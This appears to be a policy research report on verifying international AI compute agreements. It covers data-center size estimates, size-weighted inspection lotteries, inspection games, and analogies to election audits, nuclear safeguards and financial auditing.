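IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also removes. Analysts infer the capacity of a cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. At one building of Google's Omaha data center, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

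Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the capacity of cooling equipment could differ from the prediction of Epoch AI's model by as much as a factor of 2, though errors that large haven't appeared in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure for a site, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of it.

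Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings pose a different problem because they can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

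Permits and utility records provide a second check. Air-quality permits list the number and capacity of a site's backup generators. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power needs but is sometimes far lower, especially at the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI compared six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which gave between 139 and 190 MW of total facility power per building. It settled on 147 MW.

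An inspected state may not publish such documents, and plans can change after permits are issued. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends using satellite images as an independent check, along with other methods, to verify AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also treats satellite images and open-source information as supplements that are less robust than its main methods.

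Computing power is harder to estimate from outside because analysts also need to know which chips are in the building. They usually infer this from which chips the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time for record-holding sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites. Its estimated opening dates could be off by three months for record holders and six months for the rest. It expects smaller errors for record holders partly because there is better public information about them, including disclosures of chip types and numbers at a few sites.

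A wrong assumption about which chips a data center uses can distort estimates of its computing power much more than estimates of its IT power. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised its list of chips at the Wuhu data center and cut its estimate of computing power from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimate of IT power fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

Estimating a plain chip count has the same difficulty, because analysts divide IT power by the power each chip needs. Sales records offer a separate check on the total number of chips, but not on where they are. Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many they sell, so Epoch AI works from revenue, prices and media reports. Most of its 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Its figures are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium. Under an agreement, suppliers could hand over exact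 sales figures, but delivered chips may wait in storage before anyone installs them, and old ones are retired.

Outside estimates can expose a large misstatement more easily than a moderate one. If a site's true IT power is 163 MW, estimates that are off by a factor of up to 1.4 could range from 116 to 228 MW. If a state declared 125 MW, almost a quarter too little, its figure would still fall within that range. This limits how precisely inspectors could correct declarations using such estimates.

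### How concentrated AI capacity is

Epoch AI's latest figures cover 99 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW and a total facility power of 20.4 GW, which implies an average peak PUE of 1.3. The five largest by IT power are:

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
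| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These five sites have 28% of the IT power in the dataset. Even among them, the choice of measure can change which site is more likely to be selected. New Carlisle would be 26% more likely to be selected than Abilene in a draw by IT power, but 20% less likely in a draw by H100-equivalents.

If all 99 sites belonged to one state that allowed four inspections a year, Colossus 2 would have a selection probability of 0.32 with size measured by IT power. Making its selection certain would take 13 inspections, compared with five for the largest sites in the example state. Capacity worldwide is spread over more sites than in the example, though a single country with only a few data centers could closely resemble the example.

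Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covered only 46% of global AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are the hardest to find and could together hold significant capacity. The five largest sites' share of the world total is therefore probably well below 28%.

Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies could supply the figures for most of the capacity that states would have to declare, but inspectors would still have many buildings to check.

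### Which measure suits which agreement

A plain count of chips suits an agreement meant to track them, such as one to stop smuggling or resale. Inspectors can check the declared number directly and compare the state's total with suppliers' sales. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on chips more than on data centers, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and partly because developers may be able to spread a training run over many sites. The drawback is that a warehouse of old chips is as likely to be inspected as one with the same number of new chips.

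If the agreement limits training runs, H100-equivalents are the better measure, because such limits are set in operations. At the rates behind Scher and colleagues' figures, Lake Mariner could reach their limit of 10^24 operations in about an hour. Wuhu has more chips but would need about five hours. A plain chip count would also rank some small sites far too low. A site with 5,000 Rubins has the computing power of 44,000 H100s, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centers with around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. If the agreement limits the number of AI agents in use, the parties would need different weights, based on tests like Artificial Analysis's.

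IT power makes sense as the measure of size where states are unwilling to reveal which chips they have, or where the aim is to slow the construction of very large data centers. Outsiders can estimate it more directly than the other measures, and new cooling equipment often appears in satellite images months before the chips are running. The parties would have to accept that inspectors would sometimes visit half-empty halls and ordinary servers, and would visit sites with the newest chips too rarely.

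For a treaty like Scher and colleagues', which limits training and already requires a register of chips, H100-equivalents are the best basis for the draw. The state would declare the number of each chip model at each site, and inspectors would convert these counts to H100-equivalents using agreed weights. They would check the counts during visits. Between visits, they could check whether the site's estimated IT power roughly matches what the declared chips need.

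## How much detection improves, and where it gets worse

Weighting the lottery by size shifts inspections from small sites to large ones, so detection improves at large sites and worsens at small ones. To measure the effect, suppose the state declares every site's true size and only afterwards breaks the agreement, for example by secretly moving accelerators out. Suppose also that a visit to a violating site always exposes the violation. The chance of detecting a violation at a site in a given year then equals the site's chance of being selected that year.

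| Where the violation is | Equal-chance | Size-proportional |
|---|---|---|
| A site with 200,000 accelerators | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A site with 75,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A site with 30,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| A site with 15,000 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Any site, all equally likely | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Any site, likelihood proportional to size | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Size-proportional and equal-chance selection are equally likely to pick a site of average size, which is 50,000 accelerators in the example state. Size-proportional selection is more likely to pick the six sites above that size and less likely to pick the 14 below it.

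If a violation is equally likely at every site, the two rules are equally likely to detect it. Four visits among 20 sites give an average selection probability of 0.20, however inspectors distribute them. Weighting by size raises the overall chance of detection only if violations are more likely at large sites.

### The gain when large sites are riskier

The last row of the table assumes that a site's likelihood of violation is proportional to its size. The violation is then at site *i* with probability *d_i* / *T*, and inspectors visit that site with probability *n* × *d_i* / *T*. Multiplying the two and adding up over all sites gives the chance of detection:

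*n* × (sum of *d_i*²) / *T*² = 4 × 0.1097 = 0.44

Equal-chance selection among *N* sites gives *n* / *N*. Dividing the first result by the second gives the gain from weighting by size:

gain = *N* × (sum of *d_i*²) / *T*² = (mean of *d*²) / (mean of *d*)²

The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

gain = 1 + variance / mean² = 1 + CV²

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. In the example state the standard deviation is about 54,600 and the mean 50,000, so CV is 1.09 and the gain is 2.19. The number of visits cancels out, so the gain is the same for any number of visits until the largest sites are certain to be selected. If all sites were the same size, CV would be zero and there would be no gain.

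The result depends heavily on how the likelihood of a violation is assumed to vary with a site's size. If likelihood grows only with the square root of size, size-proportional selection detects 31% of violations instead of 44%. If likelihood is inversely proportional to size, it detects 10%, half as many as equal-chance selection. That case is plausible because a state that knows the rules of the lottery may prefer to commit violations at sites that inspectors seldom visit.

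### Violations spread over several sites

A state could also take accelerators from several sites at once. Against such a group of sites, size-proportional selection has a useful property, which is exact when inspectors draw with replacement. Each draw misses the group with probability 1 − *S*, where *S* is the group's share of declared capacity, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *S*)^*n*

The chance of detection depends only on the group's total size, whereas under equal-chance selection it depends only on the number of sites in the group. The table compares four ways of taking 120,000 accelerators in the example state.

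| Where the state takes 120,000 accelerators | Equal-chance, four different sites | Size-proportional, four draws with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| All of eight sites with 15,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| All of four sites with 30,000 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| All of one site each with 75,000, 30,000 and 15,000 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Part of one site with 200,000 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

In the last row, *S* is the site's full 20% share because inspectors who go there will discover the loss even though 80,000 accelerators remain. Under equal-chance selection, a state could take accelerators from one site and face a detection chance of only 0.20, so it has no reason to take them from eight, as in the first row, where this method looks excellent. With size-proportional selection, the state can't get the detection chance below 0.40.

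If inspectors draw four different sites in proportion to size, the chance of drawing at least one from a given group varies slightly with the group's makeup. For each group in the first three rows, it can't exceed 0.48, the sum of the selection probabilities of the sites in that group.

Inspectors draw a new sample each year, so a violation that continues can be detected in any later year. A group with 120,000 accelerators has a 64% chance of being detected within two years and a 95% chance within six. If inspectors selected sites with equal chance and the state took everything from one large site, the chance of detection within six years would be 74%.

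Election auditors face a similar problem when they recount the paper ballots of selected precincts to check the electronic totals. To change a result, a cheater has to corrupt precincts with enough votes between them. If every precinct has the same chance of an audit, the cheater may do best to corrupt only a few of the largest, as Rivest (2007), in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, points out. Rivest's solution is to select each precinct independently, with probability

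*p* = 1 − exp(−*v* / *w*)

where *v* is the number of votes in the precinct and *w* is a constant that sets how many audits there are on average. A precinct escapes with probability exp(−*v* / *w*). For a group of precincts these probabilities multiply, so a group with *C* votes in total escapes with probability exp(−*C* / *w*), whatever its makeup. This gives Rivest the share property without auditing any precinct twice. Setting *w* to a third of *C* gives a 95% chance of detection.

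In the example state, *w* = 195,500 produces an average of four visits a year. The selection probabilities are 0.64, 0.32, 0.14 and 0.07, from the largest sites to the smallest. If the state empties any group of sites with 120,000 accelerators in total, inspectors have a 0.46 chance of detecting it, compared with 0.40 when they draw sites with replacement and waste some visits on repeats. The drawback is that the number of visits varies from year to year because each site is selected independently.

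In a later paper with the same title, *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest tested this rule and size-weighted draws with replacement on election data from Ohio and Minnesota. The weighted methods cut the number of votes counted in an audit by a factor of two or three compared with a method based on uniform sampling. Because this saving is in votes counted, an inspectorate with a fixed number of visits can't expect the same saving.

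### A state that picks its best target

Now suppose the state knows the selection probabilities and chooses one site to empty. It keeps all the site's accelerators if inspectors don't visit and gains nothing if they do, so its expected gain is *d_i* × (1 − π_i).

With equal-chance selection, the best target is one of the largest sites, where the expected gain is 200,000 × 0.80 = 160,000 accelerators. With size-proportional selection, the expected gain at one of the largest sites falls to 40,000, so the best target becomes a site with 75,000 accelerators, where the expected gain is 75,000 × 0.70 = 52,500.

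Inspectors can reduce this further. To keep the expected gain at every site no higher than some amount *G*, they must visit each site larger than *G* with a probability of at least 1 − *G* / *d_i*. They can ignore sites smaller than *G*, since even a certain success there gains the state less. The lowest *G* that four visits allow is the solution of

2 × (1 − *G* / 200,000) + 4 × (1 − *G* / 75,000) = 4

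which is about 31,600. The two largest sites get a selection probability of 0.84 and the four with 75,000 get 0.58. The other 14 get no visits at all.

This rule works only if the state is limited to one site. A state that could use several would empty all 14 unvisited sites and gain 300,000 accelerators at no risk. The next table shows the state's best expected gain in each case. The figures for several sites assume that inspectors decide on each site independently and that the state loses everything if they visit any site it has emptied.

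| Rule | Best gain from one site | Best gain from several sites |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-chance | 160,000 | 256,000 |
| Size-proportional | 52,500 | 87,700 |
| Lowest gain from one site | 31,600 | 300,000 |
| Rivest's rule | 71,900 | 71,900 |

Size-proportional selection does reasonably well in both columns, though it isn't the best rule in either. That makes it a sensible compromise for inspectors who don't know whether a violation is at one site or many. Rivest's rule is better against a state that uses several sites, but it protects the largest sites somewhat less well.

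### How large a violation has to be

All these rules become less useful if the state needs only a few accelerators. Rivest deals with this by capping the sizes before calculating probabilities. If a cheater needs to corrupt precincts with *C* votes in total, every precinct with more than *C* votes counts as having exactly *C*, because the cheater could fit the whole fraud inside any one of them and wouldn't need the extra votes.

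For data centers, *C* would be the smallest violation that the parties consider worth catching. If they settle on 50,000 accelerators, the six largest sites count as 50,000 each, and the trimmed total is 600,000. With four visits, the selection probabilities are 0.33 for the six largest sites, 0.20 for those with 30,000 accelerators and 0.10 for those with 15,000. If inspectors draw with replacement, trimming raises the lowest chance of catching a violation of this size from 0.22 to 0.29. Equal-chance selection would give 0.20.

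If *C* is 15,000 or less, every site in the example state counts the same, so each has an equal chance of selection. Selection stays fully proportional to declared size if *C* is 200,000 or more, because trimming then changes nothing. The parties therefore need to agree on the size of violation that matters before they can decide how strongly to favor large sites.

### Inspection games

A state choosing targets and inspectors choosing probabilities are playing an inspection game. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes such games as models where an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has an incentive to break the rules. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, trace them to Dresher and Kuhn's work in the early 1960s on monitoring Cold War arms agreements.

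In an example from Kolokoltsov and Yang, the inspected party gains 2 from an unseen violation, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 for complying. The inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one and loses 1 by inspecting a party that has complied. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects, the other party complies and the inspections are wasted, but if the inspector then stops, the other party gains by violating again. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects with probability 2/3 and the other party violates with probability 1/4.

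A treaty that publishes its selection probabilities commits the inspectors before the state acts, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In von Stengel's model, this commitment leads the inspected party to act legally while inspections remain, and the inspector does better than without it.

The aim is then deterrence, which depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. Suppose the penalty for a detected violation is equivalent to the state losing *B* accelerators. The state can expect a net loss from emptying a site if (1 − π_i) × *d_i* is less than π_i × *B*. With size-proportional selection, *B* must therefore exceed *T* / *n* − *d_i*, or 250,000 minus the size of the site. This threshold is highest for the smallest sites, at 235,000. With equal-chance selection, it is highest for the largest sites, at 800,000.

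The rule that needs the smallest penalty sets π_i = *d_i* / (*d_i* + *B*). With four visits in the example state, *B* is about 161,000 and the probabilities are 0.55, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.09. These are more even than probabilities proportional to declared size, and every site has some chance of a visit.

The result changes if the penalty grows with the violation, as in von Stengel's model, where the penalty is a fixed multiple of what the violator would have gained. Deterrence then requires the same selection probability at every site. In the example state, equal-chance selection deters violations with a penalty of four times the gain, whereas size-proportional selection would need a penalty of almost 16 times the gain to deter them at the smallest sites. Weighting by size therefore suits agreements that impose the same severe sanction for any violation, such as expulsion, better than agreements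 with graduated fines.

A state can also choose when to cheat. Von Stengel's formulas cover a state that counts the inspectors' visits and can be caught only in the period in which it violates. That assumption fits a prohibited training run better than missing accelerators, which later visits could still reveal. With one visit left, four quarters to cover and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the inspector should visit with probability 1/5 in the first quarter, 1/4 in the second if the visit is still unused and 1/3 in the third, and otherwise visit in the fourth. A state that waits for the visit before cheating will still be able to cheat without being caught 60% of the time.

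### Unequal items in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have used a form of size-proportional selection for decades. In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) divides a facility's material into strata, which are groups of similar items, and calculates how many items to check in each:

*n_k* = *N_k* × (1 − β^(*x_k* / *M*))

Here *N_k* is the number of items in the stratum, *x_k* the amount of material in each, *M* the amount that inspectors want to catch, and β the chance they will accept of missing it. For *M* = 1,500 kg of uranium and β = 0.05, inspectors check 470 items in a stratum of 12,000 items with 20 kg each. In a stratum of 47,760 items with 5 kg each, they check 475. The second stratum has about four times as many items but about the same amount of uranium, so it gets almost the same number of checks.

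The manual also shows that a state can't improve its odds of avoiding detection by spreading its theft across strata. If it takes *M_k* from stratum *k*, inspectors miss that loss with probability β^(*M_k* / *M*). Multiplying these probabilities across the strata gives β again, as long as the amounts add up to *M*. In a worked example, three ways of splitting 1,500 kg had a 4.3% to 4.9% chance of going unnoticed, against a planned 5%.

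The manual also models the problem as a game in which the state makes the best possible choice of items to falsify. Solving the game gives 479 checks instead of 470 in one stratum and 477 instead of 475 in the other. Checking in proportion to size is therefore close to optimal against a state that needs a fixed total and can gather it from many small items. Data centers are different because one site could supply everything the state needs.

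The IAEA's formula also assumes that all items in a stratum contain the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, found that the amounts usually differ somewhat. They examined how unequal weights affect the chance of detection, first with weights clustered around a few values and then with a more general scatter, and derived adjusted sample sizes for one diversion strategy.

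The assumption was still in use when Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) returned to it in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*. They modeled a state that takes material by emptying as few items as possible. When items vary, the number it has to empty is uncertain, and so is the sample size inspectors need. Norman and colleagues therefore judged sampling plans by expected sample size, as a measure of cost, and by expected selection probability.

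The error can be large when sizes differ as much as they do in the example state. A planner who assumed that the state had 20 sites of 50,000 accelerators each would expect it to empty four sites to get 200,000. Equal-chance selection would then have a 62% chance of catching the state. But the state could get the same number by emptying one of the two largest sites, and the chance of catching it would be 20%.

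Bevill and colleagues give a nuclear example with invented but representative figures for a uranium enrichment plant. A significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, and a single cylinder of enriched uranium holds 60 kg. Inspectors check 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so a state that empties one has an 8.8% chance of being caught by those checks. It can take the remaining 15 kg from depleted uranium, which raises the total chance of detection only to 11.2%.

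The IAEA's usual remedy is to put large items in a separate stratum with its own sampling plan. An AI agreement could do the same by reserving some visits for the largest sites, or by visiting all of them.

### When a visit does not expose the violation

The comparisons so far assume that a visit always succeeds. Bevill and colleagues separate detection into selecting a falsified item and identifying it as false. If a visit to a violating site exposes the violation with probability *e*, the chance of detection at a single site falls to *e* × π_i. For a group of sites and draws with replacement, it becomes

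1 − (1 − *e* × *S*)^*n*

provided that each visit has a fresh chance of success. For a group with 120,000 accelerators, four visits that succeed half the time give 0.22 instead of 0.40. Inspectors would need eight such visits to get back to 0.39.

If *e* were the same everywhere, both rules would lose the same proportion of their detections at any site. But a fixed number of missing accelerators is harder to find at a large site. Suppose 1,500 are missing and inspectors look for 30 randomly chosen serial numbers on each visit.

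| Site with 1,500 missing | Chance that a visit exposes it | Detection, equal-chance | Detection, size-proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 75,000 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 30,000 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

A state would hide this violation at one of the largest sites under equal-chance selection, with a 0.04 chance of being caught, and at one of the smallest under size-proportional selection, with a 0.06 chance. If inspectors checked 300 serial numbers instead, a visit to one of the largest sites would expose the violation 90% of the time. The state's best option would then carry a 0.18 chance of detection under equal-chance selection, but still 0.06 under size-proportional selection. For a violation this small, thorough visits to sites chosen with equal probability are the better defense, as Rivest's trimming rule also implies.

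A visit can fail because of deception as well as random sampling error. In the Super Micro smuggling case, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of replica servers at the company's storage sites to deceive inspectors.

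The manufacturer audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that, according to prosecutors, an auditor who should have been on site for one inspection was away enjoying himself at the front company's expense.

Some of the same replicas reappeared when the US Department of Commerce came to inspect. Surveillance cameras filmed one of the defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker preparing them, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that this happened in December 2025 and that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Another of the three defendants, Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges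 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

One case can't show how often inspections fail, but it does undermine the repeated-visit formula's assumption that each visit is an independent chance of detection. Replicas that pass one inspection may well pass the next. If they do, the six-year figure of 95% is far too high.

The chance of exposure may also depend on the lottery. Under size-proportional selection, a state knows that inspectors will visit each of its largest sites in about four years out of five, so preparing replicas there is worth the expense. If the preparations cut the chance of exposure at those sites to a quarter, detection would fall from 0.80 to 0.20, which is no better than equal-chance selection at a site where the state had prepared nothing.

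Replicas should be harder to pass off in a working data center than in a warehouse of boxed servers, because inspectors can choose machines and watch them run. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing working equipment. An inspectorate might have to make fewer visits to make time for these tests, but they can still be worthwhile. If replicas mean that only one visit in four to a data center with a violation exposes it, four visits have an 11% chance of catching a group with 120,000 accelerators. Eight visits would raise this to 22%, while four visits with tests that always expose replicas would raise it to 40%.

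## Why a state gains by understating a facility

The detection figures so far assume that the state declares every site's true size. But because the chance of selection depends on declared size, the state can make a visit to a site less likely by declaring fewer accelerators there.

Suppose the example state declares one of its two largest sites at 50,000 accelerators instead of 200,000. The declared total falls to 850,000, and the site's selection probability falls from 0.80 to 4 × 50,000 / 850,000 = 0.24. Inspectors still make four visits, so every other site's selection probability rises.

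| Site | All sizes true | One site understated |
|---|---|---|
| The understated site | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| The other site with 200,000 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Each site with 75,000 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Each site with 30,000 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Each site with 15,000 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

If the false figure stays in place, inspectors need six years instead of one to reach an 80% chance of visiting the facility.

### How the probability responds to the declared size

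If *R* is the declared total of all the other sites, a site that declares *d* accelerators has a selection probability of *n* × *d* / (*R* + *d*). The elasticity of this probability, meaning the percentage by which it changes when *d* changes by 1%, is

*R* / (*R* + *d*) = 1 − *d* / *T*

If a site has 200,000 of the state's 1,000,000 accelerators, declaring 1% fewer there lowers its chance of inspection by 0.8%, an elasticity of 0.80. The chance falls by less than 1% because the cut also shrinks the declared total, which partly offsets the drop in the site's share. For a site with 15,000 accelerators, the elasticity is 0.985, so the chance falls almost in proportion to the cut.

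A site declared at size zero has no chance of being selected, and neither does a site left out of the declaration. If the state omits one of the two largest sites, that site is never visited, the declared total falls to 800,000, and the other largest site is certain to be visited.

A site declared at zero still has an address in the register, so inspectors could ask why a supposedly empty building needs so much cooling. If the site isn't in the register, they would first have to find it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centers, since these buildings need many specialized components besides chips, but predicts that underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centers would be hard to find.

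### A state with a violation to hide

Suppose the state is carrying out a prohibited training run at the site with 200,000 accelerators. The run is worth *B* to the state if inspectors don't come. If they do, they discover it, and the state loses *B* and pays a penalty *F*. If it has also declared a false size, it pays an extra penalty *S*. Let *p* be the selection probability at the true size and *q* the probability at the declared size. The state's expected payoffs are

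- with the true size declared: *B* − *p* × (*B* + *F*)
- with a smaller size declared: *B* − *q* × (*B* + *F* + *S*)

The smaller figure is better for the state when

*q* / *p* < (*B* + *F*) / (*B* + *F* + *S*)

Without an extra penalty, the right-hand side is 1 and the state gains from any understatement. In the example, *q* / *p* is 0.235 / 0.80 = 0.29, so *S* has to be at least 2.4 times (*B* + *F*) to remove the gain.

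For a site with true size *D* in a state with true total *T*, the extra penalty needed is

*S* / (*B* + *F*) = (1 − *D* / *T*) × (*D* − *d*) / *d*

The table applies this to one of the largest sites.

| Declared size | Selection probability | Extra penalty needed, as a multiple of *B* + *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 150,000 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 50,000 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
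| 15,000 | 0.07 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 159 |
| 0 | 0 | no penalty is enough |

The required penalty grows without limit as the declared size *d* approaches zero, because *d* is in the denominator. The state incurs the penalty *S* only if inspectors come, and the chance of a visit shrinks to zero with *d*. For any finite penalty, some declared size is therefore small enough to make understatement worthwhile.

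A fixed penalty deters small understatements but encourages large ones. If *S* equals *B* + *F*, declaring 150,000 or 100,000 is worse for the state than declaring the truth, but declaring anything below about 89,000 is better. A fine for each undeclared accelerator doesn't solve this, because it would have to be 0.8 × (*B* + *F*) / *d*, which also grows without limit as *d* approaches zero.

In practice, declaring 1,000 accelerators at a site whose cooling towers suggest 200,000 would attract attention. But that protection comes from outside evidence, and random selection adds nothing unless the parties give every site a minimum chance of a visit.

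### Heavier penalties for the violation itself

Raising the penalty *F* makes a state less willing to violate, but it makes a state that violates anyway more eager to avoid inspectors. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If the penalty for a prohibited training run were five times the gain, *B* + *F* would be six times the gain, and the extra penalty needed to deter a declaration of 50,000 would be 14.4 times the gain. If the penalty were ten times the gain, the extra penalty would be 26.4 times the gain.

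Penalties of this size might still deter the violation altogether. If the state declared the site's true size, a penalty of a quarter of the gain would make the run unprofitable. If it declared 50,000 accelerators, the total penalty would have to be 3.25 times the gain. A penalty of five times the gain would be enough to deter the run at that declared size, but the run becomes profitable again if the state declares fewer than about 34,800. If the penalty were ten times the gain, the state would have to declare fewer than about 18,600 for the run to be profitable.

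Das and colleagues study how to audit people who report their own circumstances. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Applicants gain by reporting too little, so low reports are the ones worth checking. In the model, an auditor who wants two false reports to be equally unattractive has to check the more rewarding one more often. Size-proportional selection does the reverse, because inspectors are least likely to check the low declarations that a dishonest state would most like to make.

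### What penalties between states can consist of

No court can fine a state the way a regulator fines an exporter, so the punishment for cheating is losing the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose between pausing their AI programs and secretly advancing them. If one government cheats and the other finds out in time, the other can restart its own program, and the two are then in a race.

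*S* can therefore only be small, because once the rival has restarted its program in response to a prohibited training run, it has few further sanctions to impose for a false entry in the register. If *S* is close to zero, a violating state gains from almost any understatement. The parties could reserve separate sanctions for false declarations, such as loss of access to new chips, but a state facing an open race might already expect to lose that access.

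Understating one site helps less if the state is violating at several. Suppose it is running prohibited training at both of its largest sites, and inspectors decide independently whether to visit each one. With true declarations, the chance that they visit at least one is 0.960. If the state declares one site at 50,000, the chance is 0.955, because the other site's chance of a visit rises from 0.80 to 0.94. If it declares both at 50,000, the chance falls to 0.49. Such a state would have to understate every large site it was using for prohibited training, which gives outside observers more false figures to notice.

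### A compliant state that wants to avoid a visit

Even if everything at a site is permitted, a state may understate the site's size to reduce the chance of a visit that could expose military or commercial secrets. States have previously accepted weaker verification to avoid visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering.

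Suppose a visit to the sensitive site costs the state *C*, in disruption and lost secrets, and a visit to any other site costs *c*. There is no violation to find, so the state risks only the penalty *S* for the false size. Its expected costs are

- with the true size declared: *p* × *C* + (*n* − *p*) × *c*
- with a smaller size declared: *q* × (*C* + *S*) + (*n* − *q*) × *c*

Understating therefore pays when

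*q* / *p* < (*C* − *c*) / (*C* − *c* + *S*)

This is the violating state's condition with *C* − *c* in place of *B* + *F*. *C* − *c* matters because inspectors make four visits whatever the state declares. A false figure at one site only shifts visits to other sites, so a state that dislikes all visits equally gains nothing. If a visit to the sensitive site costs $10 million more than a visit elsewhere, an extra penalty of $24 million is enough to deter the state from declaring 50,000.

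A company that declares its own site has a stronger motive to understate it than its government does. The company bears the full cost *C* and saves nothing by keeping inspectors out of its competitors' buildings, so for the company *C* replaces *C* − *c*. In states where private operators supply the figures, they could understate them without the government's knowledge.

A compliant state should be easier to deter from understating than a violating one, since avoiding a visit is usually worth much less than a successful secret program. It could also lose the agreement if caught, because inspectors who find 150,000 undeclared accelerators can't easily tell whether the state was hiding a violation or protecting trade secrets, and a rival may assume it was a violation. For a state that values the agreement, that risk can be a larger *S* than any fine.

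Punishing every wrong figure severely would have a drawback, because some understatements are mistakes. An operator that counted its GB200 superchips instead of the GPUs inside them would declare half the true number without meaning to deceive. States that intend to comply might refuse to join an agreement that treated such an error like a secret training run.

### The same weakness in financial auditing

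Auditors often choose which invoices or customer balances to check by monetary-unit sampling, a form of size-proportional selection that measures size in money instead of accelerators. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, the method was apparently first used by Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented results in 1963. *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods* (Horgan, 1998) cites a 1988 study in which all twelve national accounting firms in the United States used it to some degree.

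The auditor can pick dollars with the same systematic draw used for sites. *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, describes how some auditors picture each dollar as a hook that snags the whole balance containing it. If the auditor picks every 5,000th dollar, a balance recorded at $2,500 has a 50% chance of selection, and any balance of $5,000 or more is certain to be selected.

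Selecting entries with probability proportional to their recorded value works well for finding overstatements. If a customer owes $1,000 and the company records $4,000, the false entry has an 80% chance of selection. If the two amounts are reversed, the chance falls to 20%, although the error is still $3,000. A debt recorded at zero has no chance of selection. The AICPA describes the method as "primarily designed for overstatements" and advises auditors to test zero balances separately.

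Auditors accept this bias because it usually matches the errors they are looking for. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, note that large items have the greatest potential for large overstatements. In the two sets of customer balances that Horgan examined, all the errors in the audited samples were overstatements, and in one set three-quarters of the misstated balances should have been zero. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that errors in customer balances tend to be overstatements, while errors in what a company owes its suppliers tend to be understatements. A company that wants to look healthier than it is has reason to exaggerate its assets and leave out its debts.

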